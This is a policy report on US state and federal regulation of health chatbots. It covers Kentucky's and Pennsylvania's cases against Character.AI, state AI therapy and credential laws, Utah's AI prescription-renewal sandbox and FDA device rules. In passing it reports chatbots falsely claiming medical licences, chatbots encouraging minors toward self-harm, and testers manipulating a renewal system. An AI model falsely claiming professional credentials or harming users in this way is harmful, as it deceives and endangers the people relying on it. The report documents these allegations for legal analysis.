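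The Kentucky Attorney General's suit, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), is mainly about harm to children. It opens with allegations that the platform encourages suicide and self-injury and exposes minors to sexual content, violence and drug use. As one item in a longer list, the introduction also alleges that chatbots calling themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors give minors mental health advice "without any professional degree". Kentucky could win without proving that any chatbot claimed a licence.

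Much of Kentucky's deception claim rests on the company's own statements. Character Technologies marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment and described children's safety as a "top priority" while, according to Kentucky, it knew the product was dangerous. Relying on these statements avoids much of the difficulty Pennsylvania has in attributing Emilie's words to the company, because nobody disputes who wrote the marketing. Kentucky also holds the company responsible for what its chatbots write, and argues that Section 230 does not protect text from the company's own model.

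Coleman has also sued the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on conversational AI at Google. Kentucky alleges that they knew Google had declined to release similar systems because of safety concerns, and then left to launch their own product as quickly as possible. Suing them has become more useful since the company went bankrupt, because a company's bankruptcy does not normally protect its founders from their own liability.

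Kentucky wants a court order against future deceptive or unfair practices and civil penalties of at least $2,000 per violation, according to Legal Reader. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the state is also seeking damages. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each misled user separately, 10,000 users in Kentucky would mean at least $20 million, but it might count a misleading advertisement as a single violation.

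Character.AI responded that it was reviewing the allegations and that it had gone further than the law required by barring under-18s from open-ended chats, a change it made in November 2025. Kentucky argues that children can get around the ban by entering a false birthdate, and that Stories, a feature still open to them, includes violent and explicit romantic scenarios. The ban would not protect an adult who believes that a character is a psychiatrist.

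### Child safety or health advice?

Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), published on 5 May, the day Pennsylvania announced its own suit, argues that attorneys general had moved from inquiries to enforcement and that a new wave might be starting. Since then, Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and about 40 attorneys general have intervened in Character.AI's bankruptcy, which gives that view some support.

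Much of this activity would make sense even if no chatbot had ever given medical advice. Nevada, Indiana and New Jersey had sued Discord before Texas did, and the allegations against Discord don't concern health. Kentucky's case against Character.AI is more like those suits than like Pennsylvania's. The record is fairly good evidence that states will use existing law to protect children from online products, including chatbots, but weaker evidence of a campaign against unlicensed medical advice. The best examples of the latter are Pennsylvania's petition and Texas's unresolved investigation.

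That difference helps predict whom states will sue next. An attorney general concerned mainly with children is unlikely to target a health chatbot that admits only adults and makes careful claims, but a companion app popular with teenagers is an obvious target, whether or not its characters claim to be doctors.

### What each route must prove and can win

| | Licensing law, as Pennsylvania's board used it | Consumer-protection law, as attorneys general used it |
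|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | Someone without a licence practised medicine, offered to, or claimed authority to | The company misled people about something important, or treated them unfairly |
| Whose words matter | The chatbot's, which a court must attribute to the company | Often the company's own advertising, safety promises or privacy terms |
| Proof of harm | Not needed | Usually not needed for deception, but central to unfairness |
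| Effect of a clear warning | Weak against a charge of giving treatment, arguable against holding out | Potentially strong against a charge of deception |
| What the state can win | An order to stop | An order to stop, penalties, repayment and new disclosure duties |

When a chatbot claims to hold a licence, a licensing case is quicker to prepare than a consumer-protection case. Pennsylvania's investigator obtained the central evidence in one session, while Texas had to demand information from two companies. But a state can learn things from such demands that it cannot learn by talking to a chatbot, and evidence of what the company knew may help to justify a larger penalty.

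Consumer-protection law is least certain to help against a chatbot that truthfully calls itself an AI, makes no promises about accuracy or privacy, and then recommends a dangerous dose. An attorney general might still argue that the product is unfair. Under the Federal Trade Commission's test, which many states follow in some form, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The company would reply that users could have asked a doctor and that its assistant helps far more people than it harms. Both arguments would need evidence about real users. A licensing board would not have to weigh benefits against injuries, but it would have to persuade a court that giving the advice counted as practicing medicine.

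Settlements let attorneys general avoid some of these questions. Texas obtained five years of disclosure duties from Pieces without proving that the company's claimed error rate was false. A company facing thousands of possible violations has a strong reason to accept similar terms. But the agreement binds only Pieces, and it gives other states no ruling to cite against a company that refuses to settle.

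## State laws written for AI doctors and therapists

Many legislators disagreed with Brown's view that existing law makes an AI statute unnecessary. In 2025 California, Illinois and Nevada each passed a law on AI that acts like a doctor or therapist. California's law mostly clarifies who is responsible when a chatbot breaks existing rules on false titles. The Illinois and Nevada laws go further, because they can apply to a chatbot that provides therapy even if it doesn't claim a licence.

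### California's ban on false credentials

California's AB 489 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*. The state already prohibited people without a licence from using titles and phrases that imply they have one. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), makes those bans enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its "advertising or functionality". It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is providing the AI's advice.

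California's AB 489 applies to every health profession the state licenses and has no exemptions, even for fiction. Each profession's board enforces it, so the Board of Psychology would handle a case about a chatbot posing as a psychologist, and the Medical Board would handle one about a chatbot posing as a psychiatrist. A board can ask a court for an injunction. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The law sets no fine, but it extends bans that already carry criminal penalties.

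California officials differed on whether the state needed this law. In the *Legislative Analysis* (2025), the Medical Board of California's staff concluded that the board's practice act already prohibited the conduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) similarly describes the bill as making it "crystal clear" that existing laws apply to AI. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) notes that those laws explicitly covered only people and corporations posing as medical providers. A company accused over claims a chatbot made before 2026 could cite that analysis in its defence.

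The Assembly passed the bill 79–0, and the Senate committee knew of no opposition. A ban on false credentials has little effect on a company unless its product depends on claiming them.

For the new law, the Medical Board planned only a newsletter article and a code for tracking complaints. As of early December 2026, no California board appears to have announced a case under AB 489.

### Illinois and Nevada's limits on AI therapy

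Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. A company can therefore break the law even if its chatbot truthfully calls itself an AI, a case that a ban on false titles would not cover.

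The act also bars licensed therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make its own therapeutic decisions or detect emotions, though they may use it for scheduling, billing and record-keeping. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so these limits apparently do not apply to psychiatrists.

The exemptions cover religious counselling, peer support, and self-help and educational materials that do not purport to offer therapy. The self-help exemption will probably be the most disputed. An assistant that talks someone through a panic attack arguably improves their mental health, but OpenAI could reply that it offers a general tool, not a therapy service, and that the assistant's response is closer to a self-help book. As in device law, much would depend on how the company designed and marketed the product.

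The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after holding its own hearing, whereas Pennsylvania's board must first persuade a judge. However, the act does not mention injunctions, the only remedy Pennsylvania's board requested in its petition.

Nevada's AB 406 took effect on 1 July 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada passes law limiting AI use for mental and behavioral healthcare* (2025). It applies to anyone who operates or provides an AI system. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bans claims that a system can provide professional mental health care or is a therapist, psychiatrist or doctor. It also bans any system "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. Self-help products that do not claim to offer professional care are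 exempt, as are tools that help professionals with paperwork. The state can sue for up to $15,000 per violation.

Both of Nevada's bans have limits. The second probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, which is not specifically programmed for therapy, no matter how many people use it that way. Under the first, when a chatbot makes a false claim about itself, the state must show that the company "knowingly" caused or programmed it to do so. After Pennsylvania's suit, Character Technologies would struggle to deny knowing that its characters claim credentials, but it could argue that it did not know about a particular claim. The provisions Pennsylvania relies on don't require proof of knowledge, so they are easier to enforce in this respect than Nevada's newer law.

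Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that AB 406 could deny residents safe and effective treatment. The wording of the state laws gives that criticism some support, because neither Nevada nor Illinois exempts FDA-cleared products. A therapy chatbot that passed FDA review could still be illegal in both states, unless federal device law overrode the bans.

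Neither state appears to have announced a penalty under its law in more than a year, which could mean that companies have complied or that nobody has checked.

### Emilie under California's law

The table compares the case Pennsylvania's board has brought with the one California's Medical Board could bring under AB 489 if the investigator who talked to Emilie had been in Sacramento instead of Harrisburg.

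| Question | Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act | California's AB 489 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the company? | Probably, as a "person" | Yes, as an entity that develops or deploys the system |
| Is the company responsible for Emilie's words? | Disputed, and the act gives no specific answer for software | Probably, if the words are part of the system's "functionality" |
| Is the false licence claim enough? | Probably | Yes, if a court takes the claim seriously despite the fiction label |
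| What if Emilie had given advice but claimed no licence? | The board would have to show that the advice was practice | AB 489 would not apply, so the board would need the older practice act |
| What can the board win? | An injunction | An injunction, and any other remedy the board already has |

AB 489 helps most on the second question. It makes the developer and the deployer responsible for the terms their system uses, and Character Technologies is both, so California's board would not need a theory of how software acts on a company's behalf. The company could still argue that a user-written profile is not part of the system's functionality, but that argument would not cover the licence number.

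AB 489's second rule, which bans implying that a licensed human is giving the advice, applies less clearly to Emilie because Character.AI's notices tell users that a character is not a real person. A state law also cannot remove the company's defences under Section 230 or the First Amendment.

AB 489 therefore resolves one serious difficulty in Pennsylvania's case, but it adds little where a chatbot claims no credentials. For example, it would not help Bowen Wan's parents, who mainly object to ChatGPT's advice on her epilepsy drug, not to a false title. Brown is close to right about false credentials, since a state could probably win that argument under its older law, though more slowly.

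### Seven bans that differ widely

The seven states on Ruder's November list of AI therapy chatbot bans also appear in an earlier Becker's Behavioral Health article, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), which credits the Transparency Coalition's mid-year report. The laws differ from one another, though Ruder lists them all as bans.

| State | In force | What the law bans | Notable feature |
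|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | Misleading claims, and some uses of AI by therapists | Bans false promises of therapist-style confidentiality |
| Illinois | 1 August 2025 | AI therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Penalties of up to $10,000 per violation |
| Maine | 29 July 2026 | AI therapy without a licensed professional | A breach is an unfair trade practice |
| Nevada | 1 July 2025 | Misleading claims, and systems specifically programmed for mental health care | Penalties of up to $15,000 per violation |
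| Rhode Island | 22 June 2026, though accounts differ | AI therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Closely follows Illinois |
| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | Claims that an AI is or can act as a mental health professional | Individuals can sue |
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | AI mental health services that no professional provides | Individuals can sue, and some FDA-cleared products are allowed |

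Tennessee's law is less than a page long, according to LexBlog (2026). A company could apparently offer a therapy chatbot there as long as it did not present the chatbot as a qualified professional or as able to act like one.

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* contains no general ban on AI therapy chatbots, although Becker's also describes it as prohibiting them. It restricts therapists' use of AI and forbids anyone to imply that an AI's output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's or that the system provides psychotherapy. It also prohibits companies from leading users to believe that their data has protection comparable to a therapist's duty of confidentiality. That provision directly covers the promises that the Consumer Federation of America found chatbots making, which an attorney general would otherwise have to challenge under a general ban on deception.

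Vermont's wording could leave a loophole. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines mental health services as those delivered through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions". A therapeutic decision is the final clinical determination about a diagnosis or treatment. A company could argue that its chatbot only listens and makes suggestions, and leaves every decision to the user. A court might reject that reading because the act's purpose is to stop AI from delivering these services independently.

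The states also differ on FDA-cleared products. Vermont allows them if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends the product and reviews and approves the services. Colorado exempts products that the FDA has cleared, or has chosen not to regulate, for delivering behavioural health interventions, but only if they do not diagnose or treat mental disorders. Few cleared products are likely to qualify, since diagnosing or treating a disorder is a common reason for needing clearance.

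Sources disagree on when these laws take effect and how many states have them. Becker's gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date of Rhode Island's therapy law, while Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) gives 22 June 2026. The firm lists January 2027 for a separate Rhode Island act on companion chatbots, so Becker's may have confused the two. Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026), a survey published by an app maker, counts six states instead of seven. It includes Utah, which allows mental health chatbots under certain conditions, and omits Colorado and Maine.

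The seven laws concern mental health, so they would do little for the man who asked a chatbot how much insulin to take. Delaware has passed a broader law, according to Cooley, that prohibits a "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from practising medicine or using titles such as doctor or nurse. This comes close to settling whether software can practise medicine in Delaware, but a state would still have to decide which company to hold responsible when an AI breaks the rule.

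Laws on companion chatbots increasingly include rules against false credentials too. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that these laws commonly prohibit companies from misrepresenting licensed professional services. But the laws cover different products, and nine of the twelve do not take effect until 2027.

Legislators have found it easier to agree on banning false health credentials than on restricting AI therapy itself. In 2026 California's legislature passed SB 903, a bill on AI in psychotherapy. Its sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, wanted to let AI support clinicians and do administrative work but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). California therefore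 has an AI-specific ban on false health credentials but no Illinois-style ban on AI therapy.

### Pennsylvania's bills

Pennsylvania officials were also seeking new laws while suing under an old one. On 5 May 2026, the day Governor Shapiro announced the suit, a state House committee advanced two AI bills, according to Downard (2026), in *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations*. House Bill 1925 would require health care providers and insurers to disclose their use of AI and leave substantive decisions to humans. House Bill 95 would require disclosure of AI-generated content. The state Senate had separately passed a bill on chatbots used by children and teenagers.

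Arvind Venkat, the practising physician who sponsored House Bill 1925, argued that regulators were "flying blind" because they did not know when AI was in use. A licensing board can sue over a false claim it finds, but it has the same problem because the Medical Practice Act does not require companies to tell it which of their products give medical advice.

Both House bills, like the measures Shapiro requested in February, deal with problems that licensing law largely does not cover. For example, a companion bot that encourages a teenager to self-harm does not break the Medical Practice Act if it never practises medicine or claims to be a doctor. Neither bill seems designed to stop a chatbot from inventing a medical licence.

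Governor Shapiro justified the lawsuit by saying that people "deserve to know who — or what — they are interacting with online". The Medical Practice Act prohibits posing as a doctor, but it doesn't require a chatbot to identify itself as a machine. Shapiro needed a new law to require that, such as the mandate for periodic reminders in his budget proposal.

Shapiro's two approaches are therefore consistent. The administration could sue over Emilie immediately but had to wait for a slow legislature to create new duties. In 2025, the House passed a proposal similar to House Bill 95 by 146 votes to 54, but the Senate never held a hearing on it.

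### The federal effort to restrain state AI laws

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 calls for a national AI policy that imposes as few burdens as possible. Cooley describes three ways the order puts pressure on state laws that conflict with that policy. The Department of Justice can challenge them in court, the Commerce Department reviews state laws to identify "onerous" ones, and the White House must recommend legislation that would pre-empt conflicting state laws.

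The order directs the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to bring the court challenges. The task force can argue, for example, that a state AI law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal rules. It would have to convince a judge, and it does not appear to have challenged any of the health chatbot laws described here.

The order also directs the White House not to recommend pre-empting otherwise lawful state child-safety laws. That exception would protect many of the rules on companion chatbots, but not Illinois's ban on AI therapy for adults or most applications of AB 489.

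Congress could displace state laws directly but has so far declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 Congress was still "doing little to regulate AI". Downard describes a bipartisan bill that would ban AI companions for minors and require the companions to disclose regularly to all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Such a law might add to state rules or replace them, depending on its wording.

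The federal pressure has not stopped the states. On 28 October New York's governor signed a law against a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion chatbot features for children. Levy also notes that eight states had sued OpenAI earlier that month, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults. Those states relied on consumer-protection laws, which remain useful alongside the new AI statutes.

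### Why a general licensing law is a harder target

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act is less exposed to this pressure because it is a general law that applies to a person with a fake diploma as much as to a chatbot company. For example, the House's version of the moratorium that the Senate rejected would have spared requirements under general laws that treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions.

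A general licensing law is also easier to defend in court. A company challenging Nevada's AB 406 can point out that its main bans single out AI providers, many of them based in other states. Pennsylvania can respond that its act also forbids a Pittsburgh resident from falsely claiming a medical licence. The federal appeals court that upheld New Jersey's licensing rules in *MacDonald* relied on more than a century of medical licensing. A ban on AI therapy has no such history, but its defenders can present it as an extension of licensing, as Illinois has tried to do by also prohibiting unlicensed humans from providing therapy.

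State AI laws and medical licensing laws also differ politically. A member of Congress can vote to pre-empt state AI laws in the name of innovation, but pre-empting medical licensing could let unqualified people treat patients.

Congress could still pre-empt any state law, old or new, as applied to AI, including licensing laws. A company could also argue that a licensing board was using an old statute to regulate AI design, especially if the board demanded that the company delete every fictional doctor.

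If California lost AB 489, its older bans on false medical titles would remain, and the Medical Board of California's staff believe those bans already apply to chatbots. The state would be roughly where Pennsylvania is now, arguing over who is responsible for what a chatbot says. Illinois would lose more without its 2025 act, because it would have to show that a chatbot giving therapy without using a false title was practising a licensed profession.

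## Utah's decision to let an AI renew prescriptions

Since mid-December 2025, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system run by Doctronic, a telehealth company (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Utah let the AI do this part of a doctor's job by using its power over medical practice, the same power Pennsylvania used to try to stop a chatbot from posing as a doctor.

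### What the state agreed not to enforce

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a regulatory sandbox. A company that thinks a state rule blocks its AI product can ask the office to relax or waive the rule for a limited trial. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the company's industry must also sign the agreement. For health care, that is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. A trial lasts up to 12 months, with possible extensions, and the office can end it at any time for any reason.

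Doctronic and the two state bodies signed their contract in October 2025, though the published version is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The contract essentially puts enforcement discretion in writing. The licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, including practising without a licence, when the company's AI renews prescriptions as agreed. The division also relaxes some telehealth rules and promises not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals.

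The promise binds only the licensing division, so Utah's attorney general could still sue Doctronic under consumer-protection law. It also covers only renewals, not Doctronic's free chatbot, which discusses symptoms with the public.

The waiver is some, though fairly weak, evidence that Utah officials thought their licensing law could apply to software, as Brown argues such laws can. Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that companies can also apply for one when the law is merely ambiguous.

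Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that he thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human" (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The state denies that it has licensed anything. The arrangement differs from a licence in practice because Utah can drop Doctronic without giving a reason, while a state generally has to prove a case before it revokes a doctor's licence.

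### Which drugs, and how a renewal works

The original agreement listed 192 medicines. Most treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes and depression, but the list also included contraceptives, steroids and blood thinners. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, adds that the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the service would not help the man who asked a chatbot how much insulin to take. The exclusion for laboratory monitoring is looser than it sounds, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and the memo describes kidney tests as relevant to renewing it.

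A renewal proceeds in five steps:

1. The patient creates a free account, confirms that they are in Utah, and provides a selfie and photo ID, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. Doctronic looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.
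4. The chatbot asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due.
5. The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or refers the patient to a doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can raise concerns with Doctronic's doctors.

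Human review is designed to shrink as the trial proceeds. Under the original agreement, a doctor would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor would check every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors would review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state has since tightened the first step. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions of its own, and the AI office must approve the move to the second phase. That is a sensible change, because regulators would learn little about blood thinners from 250 renewals of allergy tablets. But 250 renewals are still too few to rule out rare harms. Even if none caused serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 80, at 95% confidence.

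Doctronic must tell the state every month how many requests its AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. If it learns that a renewal harmed a patient, it must report that too. A patient who ends up in an emergency department may never tell Doctronic, so the company could miss some of the most important cases.

### Who is liable for a mistake

The agreement leaves injured patients free to sue Doctronic. But the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the AI office objected that the company was in practice exercising clinical judgment, and proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for AI renewals. The office now says companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical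 harm. They must also carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure themselves.

Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, in which the licensing division promised not to discipline doctors just for letting their names be used. A patient could still sue, but the state has given up much of its own leverage over the doctors.

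### The first results

When the state announced the programme in January, a spokesperson told Axios that the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. The figure appears to come from a study by Doctronic's own scientists, which covered 500 urgent-care telehealth visits and did not test prescription renewals. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, and its top diagnosis matched 81% of the time.

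The state published better evidence in May, covering the first five months of renewals. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining cases, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. Reviewers thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and the rest too cautious.

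Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend renewing about 72. A first reviewer would hesitate over six or seven of those, and neither reviewer would approve about two. The AI would also refer about nine patients to a doctor unnecessarily.

These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a small sample and from doctors working for the company. The AI office has started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

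A more basic limitation is that the doctors judged each case using the information the AI had gathered. If a patient on a blood thinner forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, the AI and the doctor could both approve the renewal and count as agreeing. The results therefore suggest that the AI interprets a patient's answers much as a doctor would, but they cannot show whether the answers were complete.

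About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The trial had not yet tested the main argument for the programme, which is that easier renewals will help people keep taking their medicine.

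### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, even though Doctronic had promised, in the proposal that forms part of the agreement, to share performance results with the state medical board.

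The board's members argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because a doctor has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works, and whether side effects or new interactions have appeared. They warned that without this assessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, a family physician speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer. He said he often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months.

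The licensing division and the AI office refused the next day. Their directors replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the system before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They denied any financial motive and, in a footnote, criticised the board members for acting outside a public meeting.

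The reply is a good answer about the trial's first phase but a weaker one about the later phases, in which the AI would send renewals to pharmacies before any doctor had seen them. By July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

Pennsylvania's medical board could take Character Technologies to court, but Utah's board only advises the licensing division. The division holds the enforcement power and had already agreed not to use it against Doctronic's renewals. Smith said the board was "essentially told" that it had no say. Whether a state's doctors can block a medical AI may therefore depend on how its legislature divided authority among agencies.

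Other groups shared the board's concerns. The consumer group Public Citizen supported a suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack appropriate physician oversight.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, attributes the opposition mainly to health workers' economic fears. Doctors have a financial interest in who handles renewals, but that does not make Smith wrong about blood thinners. The AI office soon accepted part of the criticism.

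### Concessions, then expansion

The office's May memo dealt mainly with missing medical records. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed but does not reliably show test results, hospital stays or new diagnoses. The office conceded that these gaps matter most in treating chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

The office argued, however, that many ordinary renewals are made with no more information than Doctronic has. Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval, and telehealth doctors often renew drugs without seeing earlier records. The office considered making Doctronic obtain a patient's records or arrange a free telehealth visit before renewing anything. It decided against this partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the service might help them most. It recommended that Doctronic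 encourage patients to take one of these options and record the reason if they decline.

For blood thinners, the AI office proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal, a first supply of 30 days and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Flecainide has since come off, as has butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and gives feedback on new proposals. The board failed to stop this trial but seems to have gained influence over future ones.

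Legion Health and August AI also have agreements with Utah for prescription renewals, and Expect Fitness has one for AI-guided physical therapy. In October the state went further and allowed Nolla Health's AI to diagnose mild acne and write first prescriptions for creams and gels. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, puts the service's starting price at $4.99 a month. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription, which is stricter than the review Doctronic faced.

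Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the wider experiment. The first year of Doctronic's agreement ended in late October, and the state does not appear to have announced an extension.

The AI office is also considering what could replace temporary waivers. One idea it presented to the board is a form of physician licence for AI, which would include an FDA evaluation, a "digital residency" monitored by the state, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. The office calls this a hypothesis and has asked the board to help assess it.

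### Whether Doctronic also needs the FDA

Utah can suspend only its own rules, and federal law also limits prescribing to licensed professionals. That may be one reason every renewal carries a doctor's name. The doctor's name will look less convincing as evidence of compliance if the doctor no longer sees the renewal before it is issued.

The larger federal question is whether the software is also a medical device that needs FDA authorisation, as Aaron and Robertson argue. Doctronic's executives see it as state-regulated medical practice and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," said Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder.

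The FDA reportedly considers the programme outside its purview, but it has not settled whether the software is a medical device. In July a spokesperson said only that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation safely. The statement did not explain why software that decides whether a patient should stay on a blood thinner would not be a device.

Utah officials say their agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority. The Doctronic contract makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. If the FDA or a court decided that the software required authorisation, Doctronic could therefore be violating both federal law and its agreement with Utah, and could lose the state's protection.

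Congress could settle part of this. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* discusses the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill that would let AI prescribe FDA-approved drugs under federal safeguards, but only where state law authorises it. Utah's permission would still matter if the bill passed, although a temporary promise not to enforce licensing rules might not count as authorisation.

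## What the FDA could regulate and what it left alone until mid-2026

Doctronic's dispute in Utah raises the question of when a health chatbot counts as a medical device. The answer depends on a definition Congress wrote mainly with physical objects in mind, exemptions it added for software in 2016, and the FDA's choices about which devices to leave alone.

### How the FDA proves intended use

The definition of a medical device in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and those intended to affect the structure or function of the body without working mainly through chemical action, as a drug does. It lists instruments, machines, implants and any "similar or related article", and the FDA has long applied the definition to software.

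The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, reproduces the federal rule on proving intent. Under that rule, the FDA can rely on a company's statements, the product's design, and uses that the company knows about but never advertised.

Evidence of known use matters most for general-purpose assistants, whose makers know that people ask them medical questions. The rule restricts such evidence only when the FDA has already authorised a device, in which case the agency cannot infer a new purpose solely from the company's knowledge that health care providers use the device that way. As written, that restriction does not protect a general assistant, because the FDA never authorised the assistant and most of its users are not providers. A court might still require more evidence than the maker's knowledge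 before calling ChatGPT a device.

Cooley cites a 1992 federal ruling about latex surgeons' gloves for the rule that a company cannot simply deny a medical purpose. The firm adds that a disclaimer may even hurt a company, since it can serve as evidence that the company knew the law.

Generative AI makes intent harder to determine because the software can do things its maker did not plan. The FDA gives the example of a product meant only to summarise a patient's conversation with a doctor. If the model invents a diagnosis that the doctor never mentioned, the product has in effect diagnosed the patient. The agency also accepts that developers of foundation models, the large general models that other products build on, usually do not intend them as devices. But a company that builds such a model into a product with a medical purpose may be selling a device.

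If software counts as a device, the FDA's requirements depend on its risk. Companies can generally sell the lowest-risk devices without prior review. For a device with low to moderate risk, a company can seek 510(k) clearance by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no comparable device exists, the company can seek a De Novo classification. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

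In 2024, the FDA expected that a generative product would often raise different safety questions from an older, non-generative one, which would make 510(k) clearance difficult. UpDoc obtained this clearance for its insulin app a year later, perhaps because a fixed algorithm calculates the doses.

### Why the exemption for doctors' software does not cover patients

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the device definition, including some clinical decision support software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, and software must meet all of them to qualify:

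1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors. Software that interprets a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor therefore remains a device, though software can use a single glucose result.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, published studies or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
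4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

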